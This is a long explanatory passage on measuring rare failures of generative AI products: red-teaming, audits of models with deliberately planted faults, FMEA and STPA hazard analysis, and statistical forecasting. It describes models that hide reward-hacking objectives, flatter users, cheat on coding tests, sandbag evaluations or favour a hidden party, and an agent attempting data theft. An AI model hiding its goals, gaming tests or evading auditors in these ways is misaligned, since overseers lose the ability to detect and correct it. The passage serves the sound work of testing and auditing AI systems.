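In the survey, 46% reported a lack of resources or tools and 37% a lack of incentives. Only 14% had carried out red-teaming or other adversarial testing, the least common of the eight practices listed. The share of products tested this way may differ from 14%, because only about half the respondents were product managers in the narrow sense. People who merely used generative AI in their daily work could also take part, and they may have had no product to test.

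Employer support seems to make a difference. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done adversarial testing. The difference in probability is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 3% of respondents without a policy had done such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 30% of those with one had. The policy may not be the cause, since a company that already takes testing seriously is also more likely to write one.

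*What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, describes a study of anomaly records from unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. The researchers found that people recognised more near-misses when leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the project. What leaders reward may therefore affect what their staff notice, as well as what they report.

Rewarding managers for results alone works particularly badly when failures are rare. If the letter assistant commits a client to a ruinous contract once in 10 million conversations, there is an 82% chance that it won't do so in its first month, and a 30% chance that it won't in its first six months. At an early review, a manager who never looked for this failure will usually look as successful as one who spent months finding and correcting it, and may have released the product sooner.

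## What red-teaming finds and misses

Managers looking for rare failures often start with red-teaming. A red-teamer can write unusual requests herself instead of waiting for them to turn up. If she thinks to paste an old email thread into the letter assistant, she can find the copied refund terms within minutes. But her attempts are not a fair sample of what users send, so she learns little from them about how often the failure will happen. If she finds nothing, it is hard to know how reassured to be.

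### From scope to retest

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps that most red-teaming exercises follow. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to correct the system and test later models. The report, from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, bases this description on 26 interviews and the researchers' observation of three public events.

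Somebody first has to decide what the team will look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways it could happen. For the letter assistant, the harm might be a letter that commits its sender to paying money. The team would then consider refund promises, discounts and contract terms, and where these could come from, such as pasted threads. A team that started with well-known tricks for getting round a model's safety training, which few clerks will try, would probably never get to the pasted threads.

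The organisers also have to decide exactly what to test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions to settle beforehand, including which version of the model the team will test, which safeguards are already in place and how much risk is acceptable. If the letter assistant's vendor adds a filter after the exercise, some of the findings will no longer apply, and the red team will not have tested the filter.

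Testers write a prompt, read the response and adapt their next attempt to what they learn. Because responses are random, testers need to record how many times they tried each prompt as well as whether it ever worked.

Someone then has to grade the responses, and people can disagree about the grades. Feffer and colleagues separate risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, from those that nobody would accept in any context, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 research papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with the first kind and 19 only with the second. Microsoft's team lets models grade simple cases but uses specialists for fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where it found model graders less reliable.

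At Microsoft, the red team reports failures and the product team fixes them, and this may take several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe using such rounds on Microsoft's Phi-3 models, and warn that a fix can introduce new risks. The retest should therefore include new inputs as well as the ones that exposed the failure. If the testers retry only the original input, passing may mean merely that the engineers have blocked that input.

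### Experts, crowds and programs

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, five run by AI companies on their own models and one held at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The teams consisted of chosen experts, members of a crowd, or other language models, and each arrangement tended to leave different gaps:

| Team | Time and access | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Few limits on time; sometimes a version of the model without safeguards | Risks outside the fields the organisers thought to recruit from |
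| Crowd | About 30 to 50 minutes a task; ordinary access only | Failures that take longer to provoke |
| Language models | Limited by computing power; usually full access to the model | Failures that the automated grader was not built to recognise |

The large crowd exercises of 2022 and 2023 are now mostly of historical interest, though one of them produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks. Some testers with limited time kept attacking the same area because it was easy to produce harmful responses there. Any short exercise may have this problem, so many successful attacks may be repeated findings of a single failure mode.

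Automated testing can cover more cases than testing by hand. Microsoft's team had too many products to test manually, so it built PyRIT, an open-source tool that writes variations on a prompt, runs attacks and scores the responses. But a program that varies existing prompts and scores the responses for offensiveness has little chance of detecting a politely worded refund promise unless someone first thinks to test for one.

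Outsiders often can't tell what an exercise covered. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none disclosed its full cost. When a company said it had fixed a problem, Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the fix was sufficient. They worked from public reports, so the companies may well have done more than they disclosed. Even so, a vendor who reads that experts red-teamed a model for six months can't tell whether anyone tested it on business letters. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name important areas the team knows it didn't test, which would help such a vendor more than another list of successful attacks.

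Singh and colleagues complain more broadly that most exercises consist only of prompting. Red teams in the armed forces and in cybersecurity also examine the people and routines around a system, since accidents often arise from several ordinary weaknesses together. A red team testing the letter assistant might visit a client firm and discover that clerks send 60 letters an hour and no longer read them. No prompt would reveal this, but it largely determines whether an invented refund reaches a customer.

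### A hundred products at Microsoft

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, both standalone models and complete applications. The team looked for security flaws and harmful content.

It found that simple, hand-written attacks often worked as well as methods that use a model's internal calculations, and sometimes better. One reason is that the model is only one part of a product, so an attacker can combine a weakness in the model with another in the surrounding software. A team that tests the model alone will miss the combination.

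Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that a harmful response to an innocent user is probably worse than the same response to someone who worked hard to get it, although most research assumes an attacker. In one case, they tested an image generator with prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. Anyone could have typed these prompts. The team generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people's genders by hand. A single image of a female secretary would not have shown bias, but 50 images let the team estimate how the program usually depicted each role. Fifty images would still be far too few to reveal a rare failure.

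Their account is good evidence that red-teaming finds real problems in real products. It can't establish what share of the problems the team found, because nobody knows how many there were.

### Why the findings do not give a rate

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts on the letter assistant, and 50 of them produce an invented refund. That 5% rate depends as much on what the testers chose to try as on the product. If they had discovered on the first morning that pasted threads trigger the failure, and had spent the week on them, the rate might have been 90%.

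Red-teamers can measure the elicitation probability by repeating a prompt, but they learn almost nothing about how often users send it. The red team would have reported the same thing about the pasted threads whether clerks used them in 20 of their 2 million conversations, causing 20 bad letters a month, or in one conversation out of 100, causing 20,000.

The rule of three does not help when a red team finds nothing, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of real use. A clean result from 3,000 attempts to provoke insults gives no upper bound on the rate of invented refunds. But a clean result from 3,000 attempts by someone who understands refund disputes could be better evidence than one from 3,000 random conversations. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the team was to find the failure if it existed, and a manager seldom has a figure for this.

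A developer could roughly estimate how many failure modes red-teaming has missed by hiring two teams and comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing some fish and then fishing again. If one team finds 20 failure modes and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. However, the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure mode is equally easy to find. If both teams go for the easy failures, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Failures that hardly anyone would think of barely affect the estimate.

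### When one example is enough

People often reply that nobody needs to know how frequently a severe harm would occur. In another of Microsoft's cases, the red team found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component. An attacker could exploit it with a specially made file and possibly reach the company's internal systems. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. Estimating first how often customers upload such files would have made no sense, because an attacker would upload one on purpose.

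Attackers can also repeat a prompt. One that works once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against a patient person or an automated attack.

The reply also works for accidents if they are costly enough. Suppose a repair to the letter assistant costs $100,000, and the product handles 24 million conversations a year. A repair that prevents ruinous contracts costing $10 million each pays for itself within a year if they would otherwise occur more than once in 2.4 billion conversations. A red team that produced such a contract in one week has good reason to recommend the repair, even with no idea of the true rate. But if the failure is a wrong date that costs a dollar to correct, the repair pays for itself within a year only if the date is wrong more than once in 240 conversations, so the manager needs to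 know the rate.

She also needs one when the team returns with 40 findings and the engineers can fix only ten before release. In practice, findings seem to lead to fixes rather than delays. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

One example of a failure may not be enough to guide the repair. The usual remedy is to train the model on the prompts that made it fail, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that this can leave the underlying problem in place. For example, an assistant trained to ignore refund terms in email threads might still copy them from an attached document.

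### Searching for faults that researchers planted

To learn how much a search misses, researchers train a fault into a model and then ask people or programs to find it without telling them what it is. This is the only design in which the researchers know in advance what there is to find.

In the best-known experiment, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its responses were scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The experiment is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot search for it again.

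Programs can start afresh on each attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language model that investigates other models by chatting with them, searching their training data and examining their internal states. In one example, it generated the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. In 13% of attempts, it found the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted. It tended to stick to its first hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the developers used the same test while building the program.

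A second Anthropic program holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to identify them. A third program writes tests for a behaviour that someone has already described. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Most of the failed runs involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

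*AuditBench* is a much larger set of targets, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. They varied how they planted the behaviour and how thoroughly they trained the model to hide it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each target and then submitted ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

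| Tools available to the investigator | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even these rates overstate how well a real auditor would do. The investigator knew there was something to find, which a real auditor does not, and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

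A clean audit result may prove little. Suppose a manager thinks a product is 50% likely to have a certain fault, and orders an audit that would find the fault, if present, 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, she should still think the fault about 39% likely. With the best tools in the table, she should think it about 30% likely.

Some faults are much easier to find than others, so repeating the same audit finds fewer of them than an average discovery rate would suggest. If every fault had a 35.5% chance of discovery on each run, five runs would find about 89% of them. Using ordinary chat, the investigator noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but noticed a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. It rarely noticed when a model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally.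 More runs of the same kind would do little to reveal that behavior, because the investigator had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher.

As with the pasted thread, an ordinary conversation never includes the detail that sets off the failure. It helped to use a tool that made the target model write the user's side of the conversation. The imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, which pointed the investigator to the trigger. The investigator then succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested a deliberately planted behaviour with a still narrower trigger. Its fixed sets of test prompts never detected the behaviour unless the tester already knew whom it favoured.

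### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault could be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, while a fault that arises from ordinary training may be more spread out.

A planted behavior could also be harder to find, because planting it may damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 small models that other researchers had trained on examples to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. After that training, the quality of the models' general conversation had fallen to about 86% of its earlier level, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by training models to prefer one response in a pair, and these versions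 were less damaged. The success of the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, improved most where general ability had improved most.

In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These are correlations, so something other than the damage may have hidden the faults. But an experimenter who checks only that the fault is present could blame a tool for a failure that the training caused. According to Wang and colleagues, none of 11 earlier studies fully reported how planting a fault had affected a model's general conversation.

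*AuditBench* gives a similar warning. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, though both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type is more like a model with natural faults.

Planted behaviours also differ from some rare failures because they appear often in response to the right prompt. Both models in one pair that Wang and colleagues compare showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time on relevant prompts, so a tester who thinks of the right prompt will see it almost at once. The detection rates above may be a fair guide to failures like the one with pasted threads, but not to a refund promise that appears by chance in one letter out of 100,000.

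### Whether access to the model's internals helps

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access, because with that alone they have to rely on their own ideas of what might go wrong. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that cause failures, or retrain the model to see whether a harmful ability is still there. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their politics. Conversations with the chatbot can only produce examples of this flattery. Showing that the model's internal state doesn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that the chatbot won't flatter them in this way. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

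They also recommend giving auditors access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. Auditors could use these to decide where to look.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor of algorithms disagrees, replying that an audit should decide whether a system harms people, and that the reasons are a matter for the engineers who repair it. She works from records of how a system has treated real people, so she does not need to invent inputs. Her approach suits a system already in use, but a new product has no such records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also describes the advantages of being able to query an AI system repeatedly, which anyone can do, and of seeing from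 the responses how it would really behave.

Tests of the argument on models with planted faults have given mixed results so far. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training in hiding it. The tools made almost no difference on models with equally weak concealment training that had learned from example conversations. When the concealment training was stronger, investigators using the tools had a success rate three or four percentage points lower than with chat alone. The three most successful tools were black-box.

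The investigator caused part of the problem. One target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, and a tool that read its internal state pointed towards competitive programming. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest more capable investigators may make better use of such clues.

In this experiment, "black-box" access included more than ordinary chat. The best tool fed the model raw text outside the usual chat format, which a company limited to a chat window could not do. For such a company, the 35.5% for ordinary chat is the fairer comparison.

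Deeper access helped more in other experiments. Anthropic found that discovering the objective Marks and colleagues had planted required both reading the model's internal state and searching its training data. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some models deliberately did badly on tests, auditors judged some of the models more accurately once they could retrain them, but were still unsuccessful overall.

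Casper and colleagues may therefore be right about what deeper access makes possible, even though today's tools do not reliably achieve it. For failures that depend on an unusual input, the training data may be more useful than the weights. A tester who finds thousands of email threads with refund terms among the letter assistant's training examples would have good reason to try pasting in such a thread first.

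## What scenario analysis finds and misses

Scenario analysis needs only a description of the product and its surroundings, so analysts can begin while the letter assistant is still a proposal, whereas a red team needs a working product. Analysts can also cover harms that happen even when every letter is acceptable, which a red team may miss because it judges the product mainly by its responses. But the analysts have no responses to check their reasoning against, so a convincing list may include failures that never occur and omit some that do.

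### Listing what can fail

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, since the 1940s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe how it works. Analysts list everything a system or process is supposed to do and ask how each item could go wrong. For every failure mode they write down its effect, its cause and how somebody might notice it. They then give three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is to occur and how hard the failure is to detect, and multiply them:

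risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team deals with the highest numbers first. With invented scores, two entries for the letter assistant might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Assistant copies the date of the customer's letter | 2 | 6 | 5 | 60 |
| Ruinous contract | Assistant copies terms from an attached document | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |

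Both entries score 60, but at the rates and costs assumed earlier, wrong dates cost about $1,800 a month and ruinous contracts cost $2 million. A single ruinous contract costs ten million times as much as a single wrong date, but its severity score is only five times as high. The list is more useful than the ranking for failures that are both rare and very costly.

Language models can make such a list faster to write. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that they also suggest failures the analysts had not considered. However, they score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so a person has to check the results.

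FMEA can also cover human causes of failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and confusion about who should be told about a problem. But an analyst who examines the software one function at a time can easily miss a failure that arises between two departments.

### Tracing who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the harm and works back. It rests on the engineer Nancy Leveson's view of accidents, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises: in complex systems that rely on software, most accidents begin with unsafe interactions and poor control, and no part need have broken. The analysis has four steps:

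1. Name the losses that the people involved want to avoid, and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with orders going down and information about results coming back up.
3. Ask how each order, or control action, could be unsafe. Perhaps nobody gives it, somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
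4. Work out why this might happen, and write a requirement that would prevent it.

Suppose one of the letter assistant's client firms makes gas heaters, and its clerks use the assistant to answer complaints. The loss to avoid is an injury to a customer. One hazard is that a dangerous heater stays on sale. The firm's safety team can withdraw a heater, but it learns about faults only from the clerks, who are supposed to pass on any complaint that mentions danger. The order to withdraw a heater can be unsafe in four ways:

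| Problem with the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A heater that leaks gas stays on sale |
| Wrong circumstances | The team withdraws a safe heater, and customers go without heating |
| Wrong time | The team withdraws the heater only after people are hurt |
| Wrong duration | Sales resume before engineers have repaired the fault |

In the first row, the safety team leaves a leaking heater on sale because complaints about gas no longer reach it. Before the firm bought the assistant, a clerk had to read a complaint closely to answer it, so she noticed if a customer mentioned a smell of gas. Now she pastes the complaint into the assistant, reads only the draft, which apologises and offers a visit from an engineer, and sends it. The safety team never hears about the smell of gas. It sees that it is getting fewer reports and concludes that the heaters have become safer.

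Random prompting would be very unlikely to reveal this harm. The letter is polite and accurate, so a grader looking for bad letters would pass it, and running 300,000 conversations instead of 3,000 would make no difference. Because the heater would stay on sale, even an excellent letter that told the customer to turn off the gas would protect only one household.

The analysis leads to a requirement that the firm's mail system check every complaint for signs of danger and send the safety team a copy of any complaint that contains them, whatever the clerk does. It also suggests measuring how many complaints about gas the clerks pass on. If ten complaints a month mention gas, and the number that clerks pass on falls from nine to three after the assistant arrives, the safety team can see this in its own records. The analysis can't show that clerks would stop reading. Some might read more carefully,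 because they no longer have to write the reply.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt STPA to AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* and warn against treating the roles in the diagram as fixed. One of their three case studies concerns a program that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. The doctor makes the final decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to use the program, the program begins to constrain their decisions. The same could happen to the clerks if their employer counted every edited draft against them. Rismani and colleagues also found that harm can arise when a model's abilities change through retraining or wider use while the safeguards stay the same, which conventional STPA seldom covers. The vendor should therefore revise the diagram whenever it changes the model.

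### Trials on AI systems

*Beyond the ML Model* reports the most detailed trial of both engineering methods. Rismani and colleagues studied a text-to-image program that artists use to plan videos, among other things. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such programs. The lead author then applied each method to three parts of the product's life, spending 10 to 12 hours each time.

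| Part examined | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the program | 11 | 9 |

With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The program would then work less well for artists from those groups. They believed this problem was not widely known. With STPA, they also found that the group responsible for ethics could deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them.

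The counts are weak evidence of how well either method works. Six filtering steps with three to five possible failures each will produce about 22 entries whether the product is good or bad. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have found by talking for 12 hours without a method. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published research, but acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not happened yet are hard to validate.

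A pilot at Google comes closer to a test against real events, although it concerned the reliability of online services, not generative AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, and the important defects are easier to recognise once the incidents are known.

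Mylius is concerned that the companies developing the most advanced models describe only unstructured ways of identifying hazards, such as workshops and expert discussions. He applied STPA to the safeguards around an AI agent that helps with research inside such a company, and found causes of failure that a less systematic analysis might miss. In one example, security staff detect an attempt to steal data but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the work finished.

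Many of the hazards identified in the 2026 applications are also outside the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. Its hazards include a request to the model that nobody logs and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors. A better model would not remove either hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers an oversight team that can replace a model's output with one from a trusted model. The team might fail to replace a harmful output or might replace a good one, and a count of harmful outputs would not include the second error.

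### Stories from the people affected

Scenario writing is less technical. The organisers choose a setting and a date, usually a few years ahead, and ask users or other affected people to write a short story about life with the product. They then look in the stories for kinds of harm they had not considered. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger apply this method to generative AI in the news. They stress that scenarios should be plausible but are not predictions, because they consider such futures impossible to predict.

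A writer who knows the setting can supply details that an engineer would have to guess. For example, a customer of the heater firm might describe getting four warm, personal letters about the same fault and waiting at home because she believes somebody must be dealing with it. A team could then run an STPA on her story.

People who receive the letters are easy to overlook because they never use the assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on risks to such people. Of the 118 risks it records, 94 were supported by evidence in the original study, and the other 24 rested on untested arguments. The review does not show how common any of these risks are, but it gives organisers good reason to invite customers as well as clerks.

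Later studies have had language models write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) prompted a model for stories of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029, with characters and a plot but no solutions. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), the model rewrites its story as if a new law were in force, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. Comparing the two versions is a quick way to explore what a law might change, but the rewritten story is not evidence of how publishers would actually respond.

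### Harms that a language model suggests

Other tools suggest possible harms to the people who build products. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name. As a developer writes a prompt for a new application, the tool shows news reports of related incidents beside it. A language model then suggests how people might use the application, who might be affected and how they might be harmed, and the developer can edit these suggestions. In the tool's user study, people were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. *RiskLens* (2026) describes an earlier tool, AHA! (2023), which takes a description of how a firm will use an AI system and generates examples of harm for each group of people involved.

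A developer who has never thought about the recipients of a letter may well benefit from such a prompt, but the suggested harms may not be the ones that later occur. A study in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) had 23 language models generate risk scenarios for one real system and scored them with a "hit rate" based on actual incidents. The scores differed substantially between models, so a firm can't assume that every major model is good enough. Scoring against real incidents is a better test than asking people whether a scenario sounds plausible, but the incidents on record for a single system are more likely to be its common failures than its rare ones.

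*LITMUS* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Its system divides an application into small tasks, pairs each task with known types of risk and searches scientific papers for evidence. The results largely agreed with those of human experts. The method worked for well-documented risks but worked poorly for risks that few papers discuss, which will often include the rare failures of a new product. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* adds that help from a language model can skew which scenarios analysts consider. If all firms ask the same few models for ideas, their lists of scenarios may have the same gaps.

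### Gaps that nobody notices

A long list can look complete when it isn't. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs was for a car that fails to start, and they varied the number of branches and the amount of detail. Anyone who noticed that a major branch was missing should have attributed many more failures to causes outside the diagram, but people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Adding detail made little difference to their judgements.

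Most people know enough about cars to name a cause or two that a diagram omitted. A manager reviewing a fault tree for the letter assistant has much less experience to draw on. If the tree covers model errors, clerks' mistakes and faults in the customer database, she may not notice that it omits attached documents. A second team could draw up its own list before seeing the first team's, so that it doesn't start from the same categories.

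The experiment also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two. An analyst could therefore make invented refunds look like the main danger by listing cash refunds, vouchers and discounts separately while giving unreported gas leaks a single line.

A popular way to find missing causes is to imagine that the failure has already happened. For example, a team might suppose that a client is suing the vendor over a letter six months after release, and everyone then explains how this came about. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete events, when they treated an outcome as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Placing the outcome in the past rather than the future made little difference by itself.

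This is evidence for more reasons, and more specific ones, but the experiment did not establish that they were more often correct. Specific reasons are still more useful in practice, because a team can test "the clerk attached last year's contract" in an afternoon but can't do much with "poor quality control". *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) also favors specificity in its instructions to a language model. It gives the misclassification of résumés with non-English names as a good example of a risk, and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one.

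### No frequencies, and many opinions

None of these methods measures how often a failure occurs. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the main difficulties raised in interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies. A research scientist described being asked to score a future risk when "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". An FMEA score hides this uncertainty because the analyst has to enter a single number for occurrence, even without evidence.

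Asking more experts does not solve the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combined the judgements of 272 specialists and acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. The participants knew about AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Some harms, such as security breaches, are also easier to picture than gradual social changes, which may affect how severe they seem. A manager can use the panel's ranking to decide what to investigate first, but can't put it into the formula for expected failures.

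The results also depend on who takes part, as several people interviewed in 2022 pointed out. One, a product manager, said that the people whose expertise a team needs are usually not on the team, and that finding and briefing them takes time. In the letter-writing example, an engineer at the vendor can list many ways for a letter to be wrong, but she is unlikely to know that clerks are the safety team's only source of reports.

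Some interviewees doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for a general-purpose model, because analysts can't map all the settings in which people use it. These were first impressions after about five minutes' introduction to each method, but the objection is serious. The letter assistant is easier to analyze because its vendor knows roughly who will use it and why. Even then, analysts can reason only about mechanisms they can imagine, and the side effects of further training have surprised researchers who study them.

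The main advantage of scenario analysis is that it can be done before a product is built. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams assessed two video chatbots that existed only as descriptions, one of them meant for interviewing job candidates. At that stage a firm can still decide not to build the interviewing version, or to leave the final decision to a person. Similarly, the heater firm can have complaints about danger copied to its safety team by adding a line to the specification before the assistant arrives, whereas making that change later would mean changing how every clerk works.

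The team's next step depends on the scenario. If the scenario involves a bad response, a red-teamer can try to produce one the same day. The unreported gas leak never appears in a response, so the firm has to watch clerks at work or count the reports that reach the safety team.

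## Measuring a known failure with fewer samples

After a red-teamer or an analyst describes a failure, the team still has to measure its rate. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses, direct sampling would take well over 300,000 responses. Researchers have recently published several methods that need far fewer. Some measure how close each test input comes to causing the failure, then extrapolate to a larger number of inputs. Others make failures more common during the test, then estimate the original rate from the results.

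### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

A single response either fails or doesn't, so a test with no failures can't distinguish a request that nearly failed from one that never would. They can be distinguished by their elicitation probabilities, meaning how likely each request is to produce the failure. Suppose the letter assistant would invent a refund in one of every 500 replies to one complaint, and in one of every billion replies to another. A tester who ran each complaint once would probably see two good letters, even though the first complaint is far more likely to produce an invented refund.

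Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to about a thousand times as many inputs as they test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 for one in a million to about 0.4 for one in two. They then look at the share of inputs that score above a given value. Among the highest scores, they expect the logarithm of this share to follow a straight line:

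log(share of inputs above the score) = a × score + b

Here a is negative, because fewer inputs reach the higher scores. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting the Gumbel, so the case for the method rests mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

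To make a forecast, they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n inputs should be close to the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

log(1/n) = a × score + b

score = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints log n − b in the last step, which does not follow from the line before it.)

Suppose a test of the letter assistant shows that the top 1% of requests have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The value of −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of what it was. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies it by two-thirds again:

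| Share of requests | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

In a test of 1,000 requests, the worst one would have failed about once in 10,000 attempts. Among 100,000 requests, the worst is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts.

Many slightly risky requests can matter as much as one very risky one. If the requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, and each produces one response, the chance of at least one failure is

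1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

Jones and colleagues use the forecast scores to estimate this chance too.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two of Anthropic's Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Haiku, and on the base models behind them. They used requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

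Measuring so many tiny probabilities by sampling would have taken a great deal of compute. Most of the experiments instead used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, calculated from the model's token probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

As a comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution.

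| | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

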